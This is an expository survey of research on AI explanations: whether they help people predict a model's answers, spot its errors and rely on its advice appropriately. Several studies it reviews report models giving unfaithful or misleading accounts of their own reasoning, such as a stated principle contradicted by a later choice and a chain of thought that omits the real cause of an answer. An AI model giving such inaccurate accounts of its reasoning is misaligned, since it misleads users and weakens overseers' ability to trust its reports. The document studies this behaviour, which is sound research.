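Knowledge of the subject should help people read explanations, as it helped the doctors who interpreted the asthma curve. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* cites research in which novices relied too much on an AI because they lacked the knowledge to recognise its errors.

In its classification of failed explanations, *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) associates experts with explanations that conflict with what they already know. A specialist may reject a sound recommendation because the AI gives an unfamiliar reason for it. The paper associates lay readers mainly with biased inferences, such as giving too much weight to the first thing they see or drawing conclusions from too few cases, but adds that nobody is immune to these. Such biases can also make people trust a reliable system too little, for example when a lay reader gives more weight to bad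 news than to good.

Experts may also be slower to change their minds. Nourani and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment of theirs, participants who knew the subject and saw the AI make mistakes early on had significantly less trust in it, while novices adjusted their trust as they saw more of what the AI could do. An expert who sees a system make an obvious error early on may therefore never learn what it does well.

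Steyvers and colleagues found no clear benefit from expertise, but they measured it only by asking people how well they expected to do on each topic. People who expected to get more than half of the questions right scored 0.600 at telling GPT-3.5's right answers from its wrong ones, and the others scored 0.579. The difference could easily be due to chance, and people who expect to pass a school physics quiz are not comparable to practising doctors.

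Knowledge of AI seems to offer little protection against misjudging an AI's competence from its explanations. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, reports studies in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contained. It also reports one in which both AI experts and novices had unwarranted faith in numbers. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which computer-science students on an AI course and people without that training both attributed human-like intentions to an AI based on its explanations. The tendency was stronger when the explanations were in ordinary language, but it persisted when they gave no explicit reasons for the AI's decisions.

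## Whether explanations help people predict an AI's answers

Someone who overrates an AI's abilities may still be good at predicting its answers to particular questions. In the first experiments that tested people's predictions with and without explanations, people learned a lot from watching the AI and little from its explanations. Studies of language models have since found larger benefits from explanations, but in most of them another language model made the predictions.

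### Early experiments with people

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, asked 280 online workers to predict the behaviour of Vicki, an AI that answers questions about pictures. Vicki picks from 1,000 possible answers, and its answers follow patterns that people could learn. When asked for the colour of a small object, such as a drinks can, it may give the main colour of the whole picture, even if the picture contains no can. It also answers many questions based on their first few words.

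Each worker got one question, such as "Is it raining?", and 100 pictures. Some predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, which tests whether they know when it makes mistakes, and others predicted its exact answer. During the first 50 pictures, some workers learned what Vicki had done after each prediction. Workers were scored on the last 50, when nobody got feedback.

Workers without feedback predicted whether the AI, Vicki, would answer correctly with 63% accuracy, and workers with feedback reached 76%. Always predicting that Vicki would be right would have been 58% accurate. Feedback also raised accuracy at predicting Vicki's exact answers from 21% to 51%. Always choosing Vicki's most common answer to the question would have been 31% accurate.

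The researchers then added three kinds of explanation. One was a chart of Vicki's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. The other two were heat maps showing which parts of the picture had most influenced its answer, and one of these also highlighted words in the question. Some workers saw explanations throughout, some only while they were getting feedback, and some only in the test, without ever getting feedback. The explanations made no statistically significant difference in any of these groups. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

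The heat maps contained useful information about Vicki's failures that people apparently failed to extract. A small neural network predicted the failures correctly 65% of the time from the question and the picture, and 73% of the time from the question and one kind of heat map. The network was trained on a large public collection of questions, whereas the workers had 50 pictures, so the comparison is weak evidence of who is better at the task.

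Two years later, Hase and Mohit Bansal compared five kinds of explanation under stricter conditions, such as keeping the AI's answers out of the explanations. LIME listed the features that counted most. Anchor gave a short rule, such as a few words that nearly always lead to the same output. A prototype method showed the most similar known case, and a decision-boundary method showed a series of small edits that would change the output. The fifth explanation combined the other four.

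Without explanations, participants correctly predicted 63% of the AI's outputs for film reviews and 71% for income records. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added. The first two columns and the last two divide the same responses in different ways.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
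| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant: the 11.3 points for LIME on income records and the 9.5 points for prototypes in the counterfactual test. Even if no explanation had any effect, 20 comparisons would produce one such result by chance, on average. But the margins of error are 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

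All five explanations helped in the counterfactual test, by about 6 points on average, while the average effect in the forward test was close to zero. This may be because only the counterfactual test used altered versions of the cases that the explanations covered. An explanation may therefore help people predict what the AI would do in a slightly different case without teaching them how it behaves in general.

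### How often a model's explanation misleads

Language models can explain their own answers, and readers can use these explanations to guess how the models would answer other questions. GPT-4, for example, answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would therefore expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, GPT-4 answered "no". Its explanation was factually correct but gave readers the wrong idea of how it would answer the related question.

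Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, developed a way to measure how often this happens. (They are a different team from the Chen, Feng and colleagues who wrote about the alien and the sports articles.) Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write follow-up questions that the explanation seems to settle.
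3. Readers judge what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each follow-up question. The researchers discard questions for which it implies none.
4. The original model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the readers' expectations.

They calculate two scores from the questions that remain:

precision = questions the model answers as readers expect / all remaining questions

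generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of remaining questions.

If an explanation implies answers to six follow-up questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 83%. The explanation is more general when those questions are more varied. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it implies answers to questions about many more people and foods.

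Readers had to follow the explanation where it was relevant and use their own knowledge to fill gaps. For example, they should infer from the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks" that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can, because pigs are omnivores. Even with these rules, readers sometimes disagreed. One explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans. Some readers thought it implied an answer about whether turtles or sharks live longer, because it showed how the model compares lifespans, while others thought it did not, because it gave no lifespans for those animals.

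On yes/no questions of general knowledge, explanations had a precision of about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Random guessing would score about 50%. In a second task, the models read two replies to an online post and had to choose the one people had preferred. GPT-4 replaced the human readers in this task, and precision was 85% to 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92% to 93% for GPT-4. In a conference poster, Chen and colleagues also report that the models' explanations were far less precise than explanations written by people.

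Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in precision between a chain of thought, in which a model reasons step by step before answering, and a post-hoc explanation, in which it justifies its answer afterwards. They had expected the chain of thought to be more precise, because the model produces its answer after writing it.

Explanations that readers found more plausible were also no more precise. Readers' plausibility ratings correlated with precision at about 0.01, although two readers' ratings of the same explanation correlated at about 0.39. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its answers easier to predict.

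GPT-4's explanations misled readers on nearly one in five of the general-knowledge follow-up questions. Nobody predicted the answers without seeing the explanations, so the results do not show whether the explanations helped or hurt readers' predictions. Someone who knew only that GPT-4 is usually right about general knowledge might also have predicted many of its answers.

Precision, which measures how often readers correctly predict a model's answers, also differs from knowing when those answers are wrong. In the task about online replies, readers' expectations matched the models' choices 89% of the time, but the models picked the preferred reply only 67% of the time.

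The method requires a clear match between an expected answer and a real one, which is hard to define when a model writes a summary or gives advice. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) therefore treats a reader's expectation as a set of possible outputs and counts the explanation as precise if the model's real output falls within that set. An explanation so vague that it leaves almost every output possible does not count as making the model predictable.

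### Twenty-eight people predicting GPT-4

In a January 2026 study, Hong and Roth compared people's predictions with and without explanations, which the earlier work had not done. In the first phase, 28 participants saw a yes/no question, the answer of a "robot" (GPT-4) and a follow-up question. They predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasons. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. The study used 50 original questions, each with seven follow-ups made in different ways.

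| How the follow-up differed from the original | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key word replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Background assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Quantity word changed | 82% | 84% |
| New question by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| New question by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
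| All follow-ups | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of 2 points amounts to about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Even if every prediction were independent of the others, the standard error of the first percentage would be

√(0.614 × 0.386 / 700) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points.

The second percentage has a similar error. If the two phases were also independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −3 to +7 points. The true uncertainty could be smaller, because people judged the same material twice, or larger, because predictions by the same person or about the same question tend to be similar. Either way, the gain could be noise. Each type of question had only 100 predictions per phase, so even the largest gain for any type, 6 points when the follow-up included supporting facts, is about one standard error.

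These figures don't fully support the claim in Hong and Roth's summary that explanations consistently improved people's accuracy. Average confidence rose by more than a point on the five-point scale, though some of the rise may have come from people seeing the same questions twice.

The reasons participants wrote down show when explanations helped. One explanation mentioned the National School Lunch Program, which provides free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils in the United States. This fact also answered a follow-up question about whether a few students are guaranteed lunch, so a participant used it to predict the robot's answer.

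Other explanations gave participants no information they needed. When a follow-up was almost the same as the original question, people expected the robot to repeat its answer and were usually right. An explanation about the animals at a Washington zoo only confirmed one participant's prediction. Explanations also helped little when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation did not discuss. One participant read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", but could not tell whether the robot would give the same answer once the follow-up changed the conditions.

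A convincing detail could also lead people to a wrong prediction. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the robot would consider police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive explanation that left out what determined the robot's next answer.

### Language models as substitutes for people

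Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, which they call judges. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. Researchers like model judges because they can make thousands of predictions cheaply, but relying on them here would have led researchers to greatly overestimate the benefit to people.

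Part of the difference arises because the judges did worse than people without explanations. On follow-ups with added facts, the weaker judge was right 40.5% of the time, the stronger one 62.7%, and people 76%. The judges first had to decide whether they had enough information to predict an answer, whereas people had to guess every time. Declining to predict may have counted as an error, which would explain how a judge could score below 50% on yes/no questions. If so, an explanation could raise a judge's accuracy just by making it decline less often.

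The judges also tended to assume that the model would repeat its original answer. Explanations reduced this tendency, especially when the original answer was wrong and another language model had written the follow-up. In those cases, GPT-4's explanations made the judges 20 to 30 percentage points less likely to predict that it would repeat its answer. Some of the measured benefit therefore came from correcting this assumption, which people may not make to the same degree.

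A judge's predictions matched people's about 60% of the time, both with and without explanations. If the judge and the people each answered "yes" about half the time, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance, and 60% agreement would give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

GPT-4 seemed a much better substitute for human readers in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. On general-knowledge questions, it agreed with human readers almost as well as two human readers agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.49 versus 0.50). On the task about online replies, it agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.30 versus 0.27), but only because they agreed so little. These readers had passed a qualifying test and followed detailed rules about what an explanation implies. A model may apply such rules well and still not make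 the guesses that untrained people would make about another AI.

### Studies with model predictors

The most favourable evidence for self-explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues. They asked 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make yes/no decisions about short case descriptions. Six sets of cases came from public records on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes and income, and the seventh was a set of moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Five other language models then predicted the first models' decisions on similar cases.

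Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, so explanations removed about 35% of the predictors' errors. The benefit remained when the researchers changed the wording of their instructions or the combination of predictors.

Better predictors gained less from explanations. The weakest of the five improved from 65.0% to 76.9% and the strongest from 79.4% to 84.2%. As with the judges, explanations helped partly by correcting a habit. When the explained model's decision stayed the same from one case to the next, the predictors wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them.

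Mayne and colleagues tested how much of the benefit depended on a model's knowledge of itself by replacing its explanation with one from a different model that had made the same decision. GPT-5 models' own explanations removed 35.9% of the errors in predicting those models, and explanations by other companies' models removed 31.7%. In every family of models, the substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The researchers emphasise the remaining tenth as evidence that models have some special knowledge of how they make decisions. The larger share matters more to a user, because it suggests that the predictors mostly learned how a capable model would approach the case, rather than anything peculiar to the model they were predicting.

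Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors made wrong predictions after seeing it. Between about 6% and 15% of explanations met this definition. It does not require the predictors to have been right before they saw the explanation, so some of these errors may have had other causes. But the researchers describe one case in which the explanation was clearly misleading. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which contradicted that principle.

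Hong and Roth's June 2026 study also used a language model as the predictor, and its results differed greatly between kinds of explanation. Three small language models answered 1,204 questions about passages of text, and the predictor had to predict each model's exact answer to another question about the same passage.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exact predictions |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 points |
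| Most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| The model's justification after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
| Most influential evidence, reworded by another language model | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
| Most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to +0.6 points |

The sentences and words in the table came from a separate algorithm that changes parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. A whole sentence helped the predictor much more than a single word. When a language model reworded the evidence, the explanation became more fluent but lost most of its benefit.

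In one example, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and the model's reasoning about the first question had included this fact. Without that reasoning, the predictor expected the model to give a year, but with it, the predictor correctly expected the model to reply that there was no answer. The reasoning had nearly answered the follow-up question, so some of the large gains may have come from leaked answers. Hong and Roth argue that leakage cannot be the whole cause, because when they trained a small student model to imitate the models' answers, reasoning written before the answer was the only kind of explanation that consistently improved its imitation on new questions.

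The least favourable result came in August, from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for surprising behaviour in language models' responses, mostly to prompts from real conversations. An AI investigator then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a model called Gemma was explaining a program with a function that produces whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 attempts, it wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9. After the investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

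Five language models, ranging from weak to strong, then predicted whether such edits would change the behaviour. They read the conversation and, in some conditions, an explanation by the model in that conversation. The explanations did not help any of the predictors, whether a small or a large model had written them.

Karvonen and colleagues next trained both models on tens of thousands of the investigator's reports, to teach the models to explain their behaviour by describing edits that would change it. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. The researchers think this happened because the trained models confidently described specific causes that were often wrong, and strong predictors could already do well from the conversation alone.

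In a further test that supports this account, the models judged stories about personal conflicts after the user had given an opinion, and then explained their judgements. Before training, the smaller model attributed its judgement to the user's opinion in about 1% of cases. After training, it did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 82% of those where it had not, so it had learned to mention this kind of influence but not to recognise when it was present. The larger model distinguished the two kinds of case better, citing the opinion in 61% of the first and 31% of the second.

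A visible chain of thought can also leave out the cause of an answer. When the researchers let the smaller model reason first and asked it to choose two television shows from a list of 14, it always picked *Phineas and Ferb* and reasoned that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when they moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts. Someone who had read the reasoning would have expected the order of the list not to matter.

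### Why the results differ

| Study | Who predicted | What they had to predict | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | People | Answers about pictures, and whether they would be right | No significant change |
| Hase and Bansal | People | Classes of film reviews and income records | Mostly uncertain |
| Hong and Roth, January | People | Answers to altered yes/no questions | +2 points, possibly noise |
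| Hong and Roth, January | Two language models | Answers to altered yes/no questions | About +15 and +30 points |
| Mayne and colleagues | Five language models | Decisions on similar cases | +3.8 to +10.8 points |
| Hong and Roth, June | A language model | Answers to other questions about a passage | −1 to +24 points, depending on the explanation |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Five language models | Effects of edits on surprising behaviour | None, or mixed after training |

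Differences between the tasks explain part of the disagreement. Most of the cases Mayne and colleagues used consist of a few named features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol, so an explanation is likely to mention the feature that changes in the next case. In an open-ended conversation, almost any word could be the cause of the AI's answer, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is why their results are less positive. They also chose surprising behaviour, which is harder to explain but more relevant to users, who most need warning of mistakes they would not expect.

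The results from Mayne and colleagues also varied widely between tasks, even with the same method and predictors. Explanations removed 43% of prediction errors for diabetes cases but only 6% for moral dilemmas. For some models, explanations of moral decisions made predictions worse. The researchers caution that the datasets differ in many ways, so the subject may not explain the variation.

The choice of follow-up questions also matters. With one of the models, Mayne and colleagues allowed the new case to differ from the original in up to one, three or five features, and explanations helped less as the cases became less alike. This seriously limits what someone can learn about an AI's general abilities from explanations of a few cases. But it cannot explain the gap between people and judges in Hong and Roth's January study, since both predicted answers to the same kinds of follow-up.

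That gap depends more on the predictor. In three of the studies, weaker predictors benefited more from at least some explanations, probably because they had more left to learn. But not every explanation helps a weak predictor. The untrained models' explanations of surprising behaviour helped none of the five predictors, presumably because the explanations seldom identified the real cause.

It is hard to know where people would fall in such a comparison. On questions with added facts, participants in the January study did at least as well without explanations as the stronger judge, so they may have had little to gain. People might find a model's decisions on medical records much harder to predict and benefit more from explanations. A similar experiment with people would need to be larger than the January study. If people were right about 61% of the time without explanations, researchers would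 need about 1,400 independent predictions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 percentage points.

Such an experiment should also ask people to predict whether each answer will be correct, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues did. The newer studies test only whether predictors know what a model will answer or do.

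## Whether explanations help people know when to accept an AI's advice

People who cannot predict an AI's answers may still make good decisions with its advice, because an explanation can help them check a given answer. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of a maze. An AI reports that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and it highlights the path. Anyone who traces the path can see whether it runs through a wall, and can then accept or reject the answer without knowing how the AI works or which mazes it tends to get wrong.

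Another of their examples shows what such checking is worth. An AI that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people recognise every correct answer. Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, accepts the AI's correct answers and works out the rest. If the AI's accuracy is a and the person's is h, their expected accuracy together is

a + (1 − a)h = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

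The formula assumes that Avery does equally well on the pictures the AI gets wrong. Avery's decisions improve, but Avery may not know which kinds of picture the AI can classify.

Checking an AI's answers can improve people's mental model of it over time. Someone who keeps finding walls across the highlighted path in large mazes may learn to distrust the AI on large mazes. They would be learning from the AI's record, as Marvin's players did, and the explanation would help them see sooner whether each answer was right.

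When people cannot check an answer, they have to rely on what they know about the system. Fok and Weld mention experienced photographers, who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it often goes wrong there. Reliance is usually defined as appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, but this definition fits such cases badly. Suppose an AI gives the same advice on two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. The lender should then have accepted the advice in one case and rejected it in the other, although nothing distinguished them. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when people accept advice from an AI they can expect to outperform them. To meet that standard, people need an accurate picture of both the AI's ability and their own.

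### An AI as accurate as its users

By 2021, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. An explanation that merely persuaded people to agree with the AI more often would have improved their results.

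The researchers, who included Gagan Bansal and Daniel Weld, therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In two of their tasks, participants judged whether 50 reviews, of beers in one task and books in the other, were positive or negative. The AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly, and people in a pilot study judged 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews correctly. The third task had 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the US law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%. Participants could gain little by copying the AI. In the review tasks, they also earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by copying.

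The study recruited 1,626 people online and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Some worked alone, and others saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- The single explanation supported only the AI's chosen answer. For reviews, it highlighted the words that LIME had identified as most important.
- The double explanation also supported the AI's second choice, so a reader might see positive words in one colour and negative words in another.
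- The adaptive explanation supported one answer when the AI was confident and two when it was less sure.

One researcher also chose phrases by hand for some of the adaptive explanations of reviews, in case the software's choices were poor. The team found no software that could produce reasonable explanations for the logic questions, so they wrote short arguments themselves. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right.

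On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84% alone, and people with the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%. Adding the single explanation gave 88%, which is not a significant difference. In all the tasks, people with an AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, and no kind of explanation brought a significant further improvement. By the formula above, people who could recognise every correct recommendation would have scored about 97% on the beer reviews (0.84 + 0.16 × 0.82), so there was room for explanations to help.

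These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, the single explanation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because it made them more likely to follow the AI's advice in both cases. On the book reviews, however, people who saw the single explanation did about 5% better when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. The researchers suggest that participants could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews and so learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants in that task reported mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for logic questions.

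The adaptive explanations made people agree less often with the AI when its confidence was low, but their decisions were no more accurate. In each review task, the AI made one mistake on the 25 reviews where it was most confident and seven on the other 25, so its confidence was already a useful guide to its errors. But it was right on 72% of the reviews in the less confident half, so people who became suspicious of its advice there also had to work out the right answer.

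Participants' comments suggest that some formed a mental model of when the AI failed, but mainly from its confidence. In the 409 comments the researchers analysed, 90 people mentioned using the confidence figure, and 24 of them described a threshold, such as accepting any recommendation above 85%. More people, 138, mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 reported using them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 29 used the highlights to skim the reviews faster.

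These results count against the claim that explanations improve people's mental models, and two of the researchers who produced them also wrote the works usually cited for that claim. The experiment tested only how explanations affected decisions, so participants may have learned something about the AI that did not affect their choices. But they had feedback, a financial incentive and an AI no better than themselves, all of which should have helped them learn its weaknesses and act on them. The explanations still added no measurable benefit beyond that of the confidence figure. Every recommendation came with a confidence figure, so explanations might still be useful where an AI does not provide one. The tasks also needed no special expertise, and Bansal and colleagues still cite the asthma curve as an explanation that informed experts instead of just convincing them.

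*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-examines the data on reviews and an experiment on detecting deceptive text. It estimates that explanations could have improved accuracy by roughly 10% in one study and 15% in the other, mostly by helping people use information already in the text. People who improved this way would be reading the text better, but might not know any more about the AI. In the deception experiment, all three kinds of explanation did reliably improve people's decisions.

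### Explanations that let people check the answer

Two years after the experiment with reviews, Fok and Weld argued that such results are disappointing because an explanation can help a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Their review covers 29 combinations of study and task. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, people with the AI did not do better than either alone. In the remaining three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, they did, but they did just as well with only recommendations and confidence scores.

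Explanations that look similar can differ greatly in how well they let a reader check the AI's answer. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can be sure of the answer. If it labels a film review positive and highlights an enthusiastic opening about the special effects, the reader may still not know that the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlight may accurately show what the AI relied on even though the answer is wrong. An AI can also give a right answer for a bad reason, and a careful reader may then reject the answer. A reader who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch.

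The pattern in the 29 cases is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification after the studies had reported their results. They also accept that verification is a matter of degree. In the maze task, a broken path proves that the explanation is wrong but not that the maze has no exit. Without an independent measure of how easily people can check an explanation, the theory could fit almost any result. It does make some testable predictions. For example, if an AI has to name the nearest of three exits, Fok and Weld predict that drawing the path to its chosen exit will not help people working with the AI outperform either alone, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit will.

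An explanation can also reveal that a system is unreliable without revealing the correct answer. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis but still does not know whether the patient has cancer. Fok and Weld accept that such explanations have helped in some studies, but they think clear signs of error are rare.

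Their argument also concerns a single decision. They accept that someone who sees many faithful explanations may gradually better understand what an AI can do, and that explanations may help developers and auditors find faults. So they could be right about why explanations seldom improve individual decisions, even if people gradually learn about the AI from seeing many explanations.

### Deciding what to retranslate

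To make good decisions with an AI, people also have to know when its output is worth checking. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) studied this decision with a game in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants heard short French passages and read an AI's English translation of each sentence. They could send any sentence to a professional for retranslation, at a cost. A separate AI then used the finished passage to answer a multiple-choice question.

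A right answer earned 12 points, minus a deduction for retranslation. In a passage of four sentences, each request cost 3 points. A wrong answer lost 6 points. The original translations led to a wrong answer for 11 of the 16 passages, so someone who never asked for a retranslation would have scored

5 × 12 − 11 × 6 = −6 points.

Someone who sent every sentence for retranslation would have got all 16 answers right but scored zero. This person would have looked like an expert on the AI's weaknesses if judged on accuracy alone, although they had never told a good translation from a bad one.

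The 45 participants were split into three equal groups. One saw only the translations. Another also saw the system's transcript of the French, which gives clues to speech recognition errors. The third saw the translations with likely errors highlighted. An outside model chose the highlights using a correct English version of the passage, which most real tools would not have.

| Help shown | Right answers | Average score |
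|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

People who saw highlighted errors answered the most questions correctly but scored lowest, because they often asked for highlighted text to be retranslated. They could see from a highlight that a sentence probably contained an error, but not whether the error mattered to the question.

Han and colleagues conclude that transcripts help people form better mental models and highlights do not, but the evidence is weak. Each group gave 240 answers. Even if these were all independent, the 5.4-percentage-point difference in accuracy between highlights and no help would have a standard error of about 4.3 points. Transcripts raised the average score by only 2.9 points, and the effect varied with people's knowledge of French. Intermediate speakers averaged 56.7 points with transcripts and 30.0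 without, a difference the researchers report as statistically significant. But basic speakers scored lower with transcripts (34.0 against 39.6), as did fluent speakers (54.2 against 71.0). Each of these averages comes from only four to six people. The researchers suggest that fluent speakers may have read the transcript instead of listening carefully to the audio.

Participants' scores improved over the game, except among basic speakers, who tended to request more retranslations as they played. This suggests that people with some French learned to recognise the system's mistakes. But the transcripts and highlights stayed on screen throughout, so the scores don't show how much people had learned about the system and how much they were reading from the display.

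### Explanations, sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

A language model's explanation is usually an argument that its answer is right, but people may take it as an account of how the model reached the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine interpreted its responses as showing, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this idea.

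The researchers then gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations in mid-2024, and the sources were real and mostly accurate.

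| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the AI's answers agreed more often with wrong ones than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as we would expect from the argument about verification.

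Whether explanations or sources lead to more correct decisions depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment, people were right 47.7% of the time with explanations alone and 52.6% with sources alone. If their rates of agreement stayed the same with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would be right 72.1% of the time with explanations and 69.2% with sources. Explanations would then seem better simply because most of the advice would be right. Today's models would probably answer far more than half of such questions correctly, so readers of an experiment that reported only overall accuracy could easily mistake greater agreement for better judgement.

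Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People still agreed with the contradicted answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, so other features of those questions may account for some of the difference.

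A reader who notices such a contradiction can reject the answer but learns little about which other questions the AI will get wrong. Kim and colleagues did not measure what participants thought of Theta in general, so their experiment shows how explanations affect particular decisions but not what people learned about the AI. *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* describes one way explanations may affect decisions. Explanations raised people's trust in an AI's competence and shifted responsibility onto it. Both changes led people to rely on the AI too much, although the explanations also directly reduced this overreliance.

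### Averages across many experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, which makes small effects easier to detect. The most direct one for this question, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), compares people who saw an AI's advice with explanations to people who saw the advice alone. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations on average. In the beer task, where participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of about five or six percentage points, that would be about half a percentage point.

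Even this small benefit may be overestimated. The effect was 0.28 standard deviations in the studies with the highest risk of bias, but 0.05 in those with the lowest, which was not significantly different from zero. No one type of explanation, such as highlighted features, similar examples or counterfactuals, was clearly better than the rest.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

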